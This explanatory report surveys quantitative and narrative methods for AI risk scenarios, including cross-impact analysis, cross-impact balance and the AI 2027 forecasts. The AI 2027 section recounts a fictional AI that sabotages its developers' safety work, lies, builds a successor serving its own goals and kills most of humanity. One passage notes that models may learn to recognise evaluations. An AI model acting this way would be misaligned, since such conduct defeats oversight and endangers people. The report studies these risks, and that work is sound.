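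Deciding events in random order also weakens their effects on each other. Gordon tests what would happen if chemists were certain to move to computers. According to the matrix, this should lower the chance of declining returns from 20% to 5%, but in the simulation it falls only to 13%. The likely reason is that in about half of the runs, whether returns decline is settled before the move to computers is considered. Those runs use 20% and the rest use 5%, which averages to 12.5%. In Gordon's other test, government intervention should raise the chance of declining returns from 20% to 40%, but the simulation reaches only 29%. A strategist using such a model would see about half of each policy's direct effect.

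The best remedy is probably to put dates on the events. An incident before 2028 could influence whether governments agree on a limit by 2030, and the limit could influence whether another incident happens after that. Each event then affects only later ones, and nobody has to guess what "if" means, but the list of events becomes longer.

### What the method costs and leaves out

A study with 10 events needs 90 conditional judgements, and one with 40 needs 1,560, which would take an expert 26 hours at one minute each. Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He also admits that at least some applications of the method rely on the unproven assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones.

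Roponen and Salo calculate that 11 uncertain factors with three possible outcomes each can combine into 177,147 scenarios, too many to judge one by one. Asking about pairs of events makes the task manageable, but it leaves out effects that depend on three or more events.

Suppose that close cooperation between the United States and China also has a 50% chance, is independent of the incident, and affects the chance of a limit exactly as an incident does. If both occur before the limit is decided, Gordon's procedure multiplies the odds by 2.15 twice and puts the chance of a limit at 54%. But the analyst's own estimates imply that this chance must be between 60% and 70%. So the simulation can contradict estimates that are consistent with each other. Asking about the combination directly would solve this, but asking how every pair of events affects each remaining event would add 360 questions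 to a 10-event study and 29,640 to a 40-event one.

Another weakness, as Roponen and Salo note, is that a simulation needs a very large number of runs to estimate the probability of unlikely scenarios accurately. A scenario with a 1 in 10,000 chance has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 runs. This matters little to a timber company, but a strategist concerned about human extinction may care most about scenarios that rarely appear in the runs.

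Their own version replaces the random runs with a calculation that always gives the same result for the same answers. They ask how many times as likely one event becomes when another is known to occur. In the treaty example, an incident makes a limit 1.75 times as likely (35% instead of 20%). A limit also makes an incident 1.75 times as likely (87.5% instead of 50%), so one answer covers both directions. The method can handle some inconsistent answers. Roponen and Salo used it to study what 3D printing could mean for Finland's armed forces. But because it uses conditional probabilities, it can't represent one event making a second more likely while the second makes the first less likely, unless the analyst dates the events.

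In *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues treat experts' answers as constraints on the probabilities, then calculate the lowest and highest risk that fits them. In the example with two influences on a limit, this would give a range of 60% to 70% instead of a false 54%. They designed the method for problems such as nuclear waste storage, where regulators want an estimate that doesn't understate the risk. For the same reason, they distrust versions without probabilities, such as cross-impact balance, when safety is at stake. Catastrophic AI risk seems to call for the same caution.

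### How AI risk models handle the same problem

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI more often arrange events in a chain or a network. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a chain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that all six of these things will be true by 2070:

1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks.
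2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, causing damage on the scale of a trillion dollars.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

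He judges the probability of each statement on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities. His total was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it to over 10% in May 2022. The total is sensitive to small changes in the individual probabilities. Six probabilities of 60% multiply to about 5%, and six of 68% to about 10%.

A chain of six statements needs six numbers, whereas a cross-impact study of six events needs 36. The numbers in a chain can't contradict one another, and because each is conditional on all the earlier statements, combined effects aren't lost. But a chain covers only one sequence of events. Carlsmith's doesn't include a treaty as a separate event, so to estimate a treaty's effect, a reader would have to work out which of the six numbers it changed, and by how much.

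*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), by Clarke and colleagues, is much broader. It maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, including how AI might improve itself, what safety research could achieve and how people might lose control. Arrows connect the hypotheses, and software can combine probabilities that users enter. An arrow means that learning about one hypothesis should change the estimate for another, whether or not the two are causally linked. The map therefore avoids the confusion in Gordon's matrix, but an analyst can't assume that intervening to change the first would also change the second.

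The project had trouble obtaining the probabilities. According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is unhelpful if experts disagree about what it is. The team therefore began by developing exercises in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. At that stage, it had tested them only internally. A cross-impact study would face the same difficulty in its first step, since experts can't estimate the effects of "a serious AI incident" until they agree on what counts as one.

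A third approach adapts the risk assessments engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. One technique is the fault tree, a diagram in which an analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by Touzet and colleagues, gives the example of an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues trace paths from an AI system's characteristics to harm in society, and also work backwards from the harm. They ask for broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little history to justify exact figures. This is more honest than asking for 1,560 separate percentages. But the fall from 20% to 11% in the treaty example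 might not move the limit into a different band, so broad bands could hide an effect that matters to a strategist.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares several such methods. It reports that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 12.5% if the steps are independent but 50% if they always succeed or fail together. In the second case, assuming independence would understate the attack's chance of success by a factor of four.

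Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with a table of conditional probabilities for each, can represent such connections. They can also represent combined effects, but the tables grow quickly. An event with ten possible yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, while Gordon's method needs only ten influences. A standard network also can't contain loops, so if an incident leads to a limit that prevents further incidents, the network has to show the earlier and later incidents as separate, dated events.

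Cross-impact analysis is therefore most useful early on, when a strategist has many events to consider and doesn't know which connections matter. A rough matrix of ten events could identify the few strong influences, and a small network with dates could then represent those properly. Jackson and colleagues argue that for some decisions, agreement between models on the ranking of options matters more than agreement on the numbers. By that standard, even Gordon's simulation may be good enough for choosing among policies, since putting events in random order would weaken most of the policies' direct effects by a similar amount.

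### Advice to AI developers

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) began with more than 100 techniques from other industries and recommended ten, including cross-impact analysis. They suggest using it before especially important decisions, such as releasing a new model. A company would list events such as rivals' releases, funding rounds and the founding of new competitors, ask experts how each would affect the others, and then test how its own release would affect them all. They advise starting with the company's own experts and asking for probabilities instead of scores.

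Their review found theoretical arguments for the method's accuracy but no empirical studies of it. They also warn that a full exercise can take several months, and that simulations concentrate on likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes. These are serious drawbacks for an AI company, which may release its next model before the exercise is finished.

Koessler and Schuett say that cross-impact analysis establishes correlations, and recommend causal mapping for finding causes. That doesn't fit their own example, in which a company deciding whether to delay a release needs to know what the delay would cause. A correlation between companies' releases wouldn't show this, because two companies may release models in the same month after both receive new chips, even if neither is reacting to the other.

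*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), by Gipiškis and colleagues, also lists cross-impact analysis as a way to manage risks from general-purpose AI. Its short entry describes combining expert judgement with an analysis of related events, but includes no worked AI example.

There is no public evidence that any AI developer uses the method. Jackson and colleagues describe current practice as a mixture of capability tests, written arguments that a system is safe, and scattered quantitative studies. The nearest example in Koessler and Schuett's review is OpenAI's use of professional forecasters before it released GPT-4. One of their predictions was that delaying the release would reduce competitive pressure. This judgement about how one event would affect another would fill one cell of a cross-impact matrix.

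Language models could greatly reduce the work of filling in the rest. Researchers have already tried using them as simulated experts in AI risk models, and fatigue would not limit a model answering 1,560 questions. Participants in the 2026 workshop were interested but worried about the accuracy of the answers. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems is somewhat circular, especially if the more capable ones learn to recognise when people are evaluating them. A sensible trial would give the same small matrix to a model and to human experts, and check both sets of answers for contradictions before comparing them.

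## Finding combinations of conditions that can hold together

Cross-impact analysis deals with events that either happen or don't. Strategists also need to know about conditions that can last for years, such as how many companies can build the best AI or whether governments cooperate. Each condition can take several values, and a scenario has to combine one value of each so that all of them can be true together.

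In morphological analysis, analysts usually find conditions that can hold together by comparing the values of different factors two at a time. If two values couldn't occur together, the analyst rules out every combination that contains both.

### From 486 combinations to 15 million

Hua and Belfield studied whether European Union competition law could still restrain AI developers as the technology changes. Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a short version of their work, argues that the law would remain a strong lever in some scenarios and become much weaker in others. The longer paper, as Convergence Analysis describes it, uses five factors:

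- which input matters most to progress (3 values)
- how fast AI develops (3)
- what AI can do (3)
- how many actors have AI of comparable capability (3)
- whether those actors are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate (6)

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield mostly considered one factor at a time instead of trying to judge the law in every combination. This saves work but misses combined effects. A single dominant company might be manageable if AI develops slowly, because a competition case lasting several years could still end in time. If AI develops quickly, the same company could become unmanageable before the case ends.

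Comparing values in pairs is a reasonable compromise, because these five factors have only 126 pairs to check and ruling out one pair can remove many combinations. For example, if the fastest development is impossible with the lowest capability, ruling out that pair removes 54 of the 486 combinations.

Checking pairs saves much more time in larger studies. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used 14 factors with three or four values each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. At one minute per judgement, judging every combination would take nearly 29 years without a break, while checking all 981 pairs of values would take about 16 hours.

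As in cross-impact analysis, checking conditions only in pairs can miss a conflict among three. A country could strictly limit its own AI training and keep its lead if its rivals accepted limits too. It could limit its training while unrestrained rivals overtook it, or keep its lead over those rivals by racing as well. Each pair of conditions can hold together, but the country probably couldn't limit its training, face unrestrained rivals and still keep its lead.

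### A survey turned into four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues, who worked at the US National Intelligence University, divided their 14 factors into three groups. Six describe the technology: its capability, the speed of takeoff, how widely it spreads, the technical approach, what accelerates progress, and when advanced AI arrives. Three describe the race between developers, the main type of risk and the main technical safety problem. The other five are about control: safety techniques, company standards, international governance, who builds advanced AI first, and where. The factors have 46 possible values in total. (The paper gives 47, but its own table lists 46.)

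The team sought answers from universities, AI companies, organisations that study catastrophic risk, and online forums on AI alignment. 79 people rated how likely each value was, and 42 rated its impact on society and security. Many found impact harder to judge. Respondents rated impact highest for a fast takeoff (88 out of 100), an arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). They rated likelihood highest for advanced AI arriving first in the United States or Europe (78).

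These likelihood ratings are not probabilities. Respondents gave 42 to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 66 to it arriving in 20–40 years and 43 to it taking more than 40 years. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities could not total more than 100%, but the ratings add up to 151.

To reduce the number of combinations, the team paired the values and averaged their ratings. Human-level AI, for example, had an impact of 74 and a likelihood of 51, while a competitive takeoff had 50 and 55, so the pair scored 62 and 53. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, the team had 1,120 left. It sorted these into four groups using k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups similar points. The team assigned each value to the group where it scored highest and wrote a scenario for each group.

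| Scenario | Advanced AI arrives | What happens | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Countries turn inward, AI remains limited but widely available, and cyberattacks are the main danger | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | About 2042–2062 | Technology giants gain power at the expense of governments, and institutions can't keep up | One of the more plausible |
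| Shadow Intelligent Networks | About 2042–2062 | Many limited AI systems become generally capable by communicating with one another, and people struggle to control their goals | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Emergence | Before about 2042 | During an arms race, an Asian power develops AI that suddenly becomes far more capable and seeks power | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

The procedure's basic flaw is that it groups values with similar ratings, whether or not they are compatible. Low capability had a likelihood of 27 and a fast takeoff 45, so the pair averages 36, which gives no sign that the two contradict each other. The team had to remove such pairs separately. It seems to have removed few, since it kept 1,120 pairs and 46 values can form only 981 different pairs across factors.

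The setting of Emergence shows how this can mislead a planner. Respondents thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive first in the West than in Asia, but they gave an Asian lead a much higher impact (66 against 20). They also gave a fast takeoff a high impact, which is probably why the two ended up in the same scenario. Respondents were told to rate each value independently, and nobody asked them whether a fast takeoff was more likely in Asia.

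Convergence Analysis also objects that the scenarios can be no more reliable as predictions than the expert forecasts behind them. For example, only one of the four has advanced AI arriving before 2042, and that split already looks doubtful now that OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

One reply is that experts may disagree about the facts but agree about how they are connected. Two researchers might disagree about whether today's methods can produce AGI, yet agree that it could arrive within ten years if they can and would probably take much longer if they can't. A scenario based on that agreement could be more reliable than either researcher's forecast. This is a good argument for scenarios in general, but 14 factors form 91 pairs, and experts may not agree about most of them. The argument also doesn't apply to these four scenarios, because the survey included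 no questions about how the factors are connected.

### Scoring the connections

Cross-impact balance (CIB) is based on the connections between conditions. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 for a study of Europe's electricity markets and published it in 2006. Unlike Gordon's version of cross-impact analysis, it doesn't use probabilities.

Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, argues that people can't work out in their heads which conditions can hold together. He cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 conclusion that people can reliably handle about seven interacting items at once. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, and typically about half matter, so someone writing a scenario by intuition would have to weigh around 45. If each factor can take three values, there are also 59,049 combinations to consider. Weimer-Jehle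 accepts that human reasoning is deeper and more adaptable than any algorithm, but thinks an algorithm is better at applying a simple test to a huge number of cases, as in chess.

In CIB, each factor has a few possible states. For every state of one factor and every state of another, experts score how far the first promotes or hinders the second, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). A scenario consists of one state for each factor. To test it, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the rest of the scenario. This total is the impact sum:

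θⱼ(l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), adding over every factor i except j

Here, l is a possible state of factor j, zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario, and C(zᵢ → l) is the score for the influence of zᵢ on l. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher impact sum than the chosen one:

θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every factor j and every state l

Ties are allowed, but a single factor that fails the test makes the whole scenario inconsistent. Most analysts use the free program ScenarioWizard to run the test on every combination.

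### A slowdown that doesn't last

The following example uses invented scores and three factors: whether AI development is fast or slow, whether the leading governments have an agreement to limit it, and whether a serious AI incident has happened recently.

| Influence of | on "fast" | on "agreement" | on "incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | | −1 | +2 |
| Slow | | +1 | −2 |
| Agreement | −3 | | −1 |
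| No agreement | +2 | | +1 |
| Incident | −1 | +2 | |
| No incident | +1 | −2 | |

Each score for "slow", "no agreement" or "no incident" is the score for its opposite with the sign reversed. For example, an agreement scores −3 for "fast" and +3 for "slow". A state with a negative impact sum therefore always has a lower sum than its opposite.

Suppose development is fast and there is neither an agreement nor a recent incident. "Fast" gets +2 from the lack of an agreement and +1 from the lack of an incident, for a total of +3, so it passes. "No agreement" also gets +3 and passes. But "no incident" gets −2 from fast development and −1 from the lack of an agreement, for a total of −3, so it fails. According to these scores, fast development without an agreement would lead to an incident.

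| Combination | Pace | Agreement | Incident | What changes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, no agreement, no incident | +3 | +3 | −3 | An incident happens |
| Fast, no agreement, incident | +1 | −1 | +3 | Governments agree on a limit |
| Fast, agreement, incident | −4 | +1 | +1 | Development slows |
| Slow, agreement, incident | +4 | +3 | −3 | Incidents stop |
| Slow, agreement, no incident | +2 | −1 | +3 | The agreement lapses |
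| Slow, no agreement, no incident | −3 | +1 | +1 | Development speeds up again |
| Fast, agreement, no incident | −2 | −3 | −1 | All three |
| Slow, no agreement, incident | −1 | −3 | −1 | All three |

None of the eight combinations is consistent. If each losing state is replaced by its opposite, six of the combinations form a cycle. An incident frightens governments into an agreement, which slows development and prevents further incidents. Governments then lose interest, the agreement lapses, and development speeds up until the next incident. The other two combinations alternate if all the factors change at once, but if any one factor changes first, they lead into the cycle of six.

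The cycle is informative even for an analyst looking for a stable future, because it shows the agreement lapsing as a result of its own success. In *Unstable pause*, a fictional scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, governments also relax their restrictions, but they do so because they fear falling behind.

### How much one score can matter

Suppose another expert thinks that slow development does much more to sustain an agreement, perhaps because no government fears losing a race. This expert raises the effect of "slow" on "agreement" from +1 to +3 and changes no other score. When development is slow and there is no recent incident, the impact sum for an agreement is now 3 − 2 = +1 instead of −1. Slow development with an agreement and no incident becomes the only consistent scenario. A score of +2 would also have made this scenario consistent, because it produces a tie.

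Changing a different score by the same amount leads to the opposite result. If a third expert keeps the original +1 but thinks that incidents don't affect the chance of an agreement, and so lowers that score from +2 to 0, the only consistent scenario is fast development with no agreement and a recent incident. Three experts who disagree about only two scores would therefore each expect a different outcome, which could be a lasting slowdown, an endless cycle or an uncontrolled race.

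An analyst should therefore change each score by a point or two, rerun the test and report which changes alter the result. In this example, that would draw attention to whether an agreement can survive once people stop being afraid, a question worth raising with historians of arms control before debating the other scores.

The analyst can also represent a policy by holding one factor fixed, which Weimer-Jehle calls intervention analysis. If governments made the agreement so hard to leave that it stayed in force whatever happened, the analysis would give slow development and no incidents even with the original scores. A strategist who doesn't know which expert is right could therefore work on making withdrawal harder.

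The lack of a stable result can tempt people to adjust the matrix. *Stability of cross impact matrices*, which studies a related method of ranking factors by influence, finds that the ranking can change significantly and that a stable state doesn't always exist. It advises managers who can't find one to add more influences, on the assumption that the original set was incomplete. The set may sometimes be incomplete, but someone who keeps adding influences until the ranking settles will get a stable answer even if the real system has no stable state.

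### Global systems and Iranian AI

The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a much larger use of the method, a model of ten global systems with three to five possible states each. Global governance, for example, could consist of minimal engagement, rival blocs, multilateral cooperation or "thick" global governance. The model has at least 59,049 combinations and could have several million. The institute uses ScenarioWizard to look for combinations in which the states of all ten systems support one another. An AI strategist could use such a model to check whether the cooperation that a treaty needs could last alongside, say, economic decline and rival military blocs.

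*Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran* (Mohebbi and Torfi, 2025) applied CIB directly to AI. Mohebbi and Torfi recruited 12 experts, three academics and nine people from government and business. After ranking a longer list of factors by influence, they kept six: government support, infrastructure and data, the management of risks from very advanced AI, geopolitics, innovation centres, and the use of AI in priority industries. Five factors have three states and one has two, which gives 486 combinations, coincidentally the same number as for Hua and Belfield.

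The study describes four scenarios for AI in Iran in 2035. In AI Vacuum, weak government support, sanctions and the departure of skilled workers stall development. In AI Renaissance, strong policies and foreign partnerships make Iran a regional leader. In AI Mirage, progress is patchy and depends on foreign technology. In AI Transactions, international cooperation leads to more balanced growth.

Only AI Vacuum and AI Renaissance are fully consistent. This may be partly because the experts defined every factor's states on a scale from desirable to critical. If conditions generally promote others that are similarly good or bad, the method will tend to find one future where everything goes well and another where everything goes badly. Weimer-Jehle discusses such "bipolar" results as a known difficulty.

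Mohebbi and Torfi nevertheless present AI Transactions as a realistic path for Iran. They may be right, since a country could pass through an inconsistent state on its way to a consistent one. But the matrix doesn't support that conclusion, so they need other evidence for it.

### A language model as the expert panel

A CIB study with 15 factors and three states each needs 1,890 scores, and experts may have to discuss many of them. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a task of exactly this size on Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

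The model simulated five experts, one each on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They chose the factors, defined the states and agreed on each score and its confidence level, from 1 to 5. Their instructions were to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly. The model later simulated ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, who chose a preferred pathway. It then simulated three modelling experts, who turned that pathway into numbers.

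Ross and Ross treated the scores as uncertain. They ran 10,000 simulations that varied the scores at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least confident. They also added separate random shocks to the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.3. They then counted how often a scenario remained consistent.

The result depends heavily on the size of these variations. In the second version of the AI example, where slow development strongly supports an agreement, normally distributed errors of 0.3 in every score would leave the scenario consistent more than 99.9% of the time. Errors of 1.5 would leave it consistent only about two-thirds of the time. A test that used only the smaller errors would make the lasting slowdown seem almost certain, even though another expert could reasonably choose a score of +1, which would eliminate it.

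The main gain from using a language model is speed. Ross and Ross say their method can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost. That would suit a subject that changes as quickly as AI. An analyst could also repeat the exercise with different panels or wording and see which scores change. The method also leaves a full record of the model's discussions, which few human workshops do, but Ross and Ross's record runs to more than 250,000 words and would take about 17 hours to read. The reasons a model gives for a score also may not be what produced it.

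The greatest loss is independence. Human experts with different training and experience may notice one another's mistakes, but five characters played by one model share its knowledge and blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right. Ross and Ross suggest using different models to play the experts, which would help somewhat, though many models learn from much of the same text. On the future of AI, that text includes well-known forecasts and stories that human strategists have already read, so a simulated panel might just repeat them.

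The people who will use the scenarios also learn less if they are handed a finished matrix. An official who has argued for an hour about whether fear of an incident can sustain a treaty will understand the result better. Ross and Ross allow for people to step in at any stage. It would be sensible to have a model draft all the scores and human experts debate the few that change the outcome.

There is little evidence so far about how good a model's scores are. Ross and Ross present their study as a proof of concept and don't compare the scores with those of a human panel. They also warn that a consistent scenario may not make a coherent story. In their chosen pathway, for instance, Germany makes a "decisive shift" in 2035, but its climate policy doesn't become strict until 2045, when a random step in the simulation changes it.

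### Stable futures and likely ones

A scenario can be consistent but unlikely. Mohebbi and Torfi call AI Vacuum the most probable of their four scenarios partly because it has the highest "weight" in ScenarioWizard. But this weight counts how many starting combinations lead to a scenario when the program repeatedly replaces losing states. In the second version of the AI example, five of the eight starting combinations lead to the lasting slowdown, but that doesn't give it a 62.5% chance, because the world isn't equally likely to start from each one. The experts' knowledge of Iran's present difficulties is a better reason to expect AI Vacuum than its weight is.

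A planner could therefore use CIB to find scenarios worth examining, but would need to estimate separately how likely each one is before deciding how much to spend on preparing for it.

An inconsistent combination can also occur in reality. Ross and Ross's study starts from Germany in 2025, which is inconsistent according to the study's own scores. The same is probably true of any society that is changing quickly. If AI transforms the economy within a few years, the transition may be the most dangerous period, and an analyst who keeps only the consistent scenarios would discard it. The discarded combinations are also worth examining in the AI example, since a serious incident occurs in three of the cycle's six steps.

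The example also assumes that every incident eventually passes and that governments can respond to it. If an incident killed everyone or left an AI system in permanent control, the cycle would end there, so the analyst would need to add this outcome as a separate state and rule out any return from it.

CIB also assumes that the influences stay the same. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their random shocks only disturb a system that tends towards a stable state, and don't represent a break in how the system works. A war over Taiwan could be such a break. Before the war, a serious AI incident might push the United States and China towards an agreement, but during the war, each might blame the other for an incident and speed up its AI development. The score for the effect of an incident on an agreement would then change from positive to negative, so an analyst who takes the possibility of war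 seriously should prepare a second matrix for it.

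## Branching stories of AI development

A strategist who has found a consistent set of conditions still doesn't know how the world might reach them, how long that would take, or who would have to decide what. People in AI safety often try to work this out by writing branching narratives, which are detailed, dated stories that split at one or more decisions. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published in April 2025. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly.

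### A first attempt in 2021

The method comes from *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Kokotajlo points out that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events aren't heading for any particular ending. He therefore wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. Some of the events seemed implausible even to him, but he kept them because he couldn't think of anything more plausible. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

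Events diverged less from Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* than he expected. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen training runs costing over $100 million, a fight between the United States and China over chip exports (which he dated two years too late), and the move from chatbots to AI agents that call on one another and check one another's work. Chip factories took longer to build than he thought. He was also wrong that by 2026 AI-driven propaganda and censorship would divide people so thoroughly that liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology.

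This is a good record, though it is hard to say how good. Kokotajlo admits that he was partly lucky with the exact years and that some predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge. People also reread this essay partly because it turned out well, and they have less reason to reread stories from 2021 that didn't. Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That challenge is a fair test of a rival forecaster, but it can't show how often the method works.

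### From coding agents to a committee vote

Kokotajlo and his co-authors also wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. When they reached the end, they scrapped the story and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out events in assigned roles, and took comments from more than 100 people.

Five supporting forecasts accompany the story, covering computing power, the speed of takeoff, the goals AI might develop, security against theft, and the date of the first "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. To forecast takeoff, the team estimated how long people alone would need to get from one level of capability to the next, and how much AI would speed up the work. For example, a step that would take people four years would take less than five months if AI made research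 ten times as fast.

In the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team only partly based the story's dates on forecasts made beforehand. They finished most of the computing forecast early and copied its numbers into the story, but the overall date began as roughly Kokotajlo's own median estimate. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so these forecasts mainly explain what the team already thought.

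The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to help build the next. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February 2027. In March, Agent-3 automates coding. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. Agent-4 has also developed goals that differ from its developers'. Safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work, but the evidence is circumstantial, and China is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

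The story splits at this decision, and *AI 2027* continues to 2030 and beyond in both versions:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| What happens to Agent-4 | It designs a successor that serves its own goals | Researchers catch it lying, shut it down and build models whose reasoning people can read |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
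| US–China deal | A sham that two misaligned AIs arrange in 2029 | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one arrange it in July 2028 |
| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors | China's government falls, and countries join a world government under American control |

The team wrote the race ending first and considered it more plausible. They think the committee makes the better choice in the slowdown ending, but they don't recommend that ending as a plan. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a safer version, in which people have more than a few months to solve alignment, but struggled to find a believable way for the United States and China to allow the extra time.

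That difficulty is informative, though it may reflect the limits of the writers' imagination as much as the limits of diplomacy. In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a story with a much longer delay, in which the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list, so it is closer to backcasting than to forecasting. One reader objected that the story requires political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, and also found it strange that the government never considers taking over the AI companies, since that would be popular and has legal precedents.

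### How the predictions have turned out

Because *AI 2027* contains dates and numbers, people can check it as time passes. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for the first year. The results include:

| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
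| AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, although some were already true when they published the story. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. To get this figure, they grouped the 15 numerical predictions by subject before averaging them, because seven were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

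By mid-2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). They had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, so this doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up.

They acknowledge some clear misses. Their biggest numerical error was predicting that AI would get much more public attention than it did, though they now doubt that they chose the right survey to measure this. They also expected China's government to start merging the country's AI research into a single project by mid-2026 and to give that project most new chips. They have seen no sign of this, but they note that they aren't experts on China.

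The error about China matters to the plot because the committee is afraid to slow down with China two months behind, and China is that close because it has stolen Agent-2 and concentrated its chips. The team still thinks the story was about right to put Chinese models six months behind in mid-2026. But if China neither steals a leading model nor combines its projects, a real committee might have more time than the fictional one. As in the 2021 essay, Kokotajlo has been better at predicting the technology than how people would respond to it, and the two endings depend on those responses.

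### The argument over dates

Lifland thinks the title led many readers to focus on the year. At publication, 2027 was the team's single most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030.

The blogger titotal wrote a detailed critique of the timelines model. Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on whether the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate or each doubling is faster than the last. Suppose that AI can complete one-hour tasks today and that the next doubling takes four months. At a steady rate, the 11 doublings needed to reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, take 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take only 27 months, and task length becomes infinite after 40. A modest assumption about acceleration therefore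 moves the date by more than a year, and it is hard to tell from a short record of past progress whether the assumption is right.

Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical objections, and the team adjusted the model. In July 2025 they announced that their revisions had pushed its median back by a year and a half. They later replaced a graph in the story because its curve didn't come from the model. But Lifland thinks titotal was too dismissive of the value of such exercises. The original date was based more on Kokotajlo's judgement than on the model, so errors in the model don't show that the date was wrong, though they do mean the graph made it look better supported than it was.

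Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later, to about 2030. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

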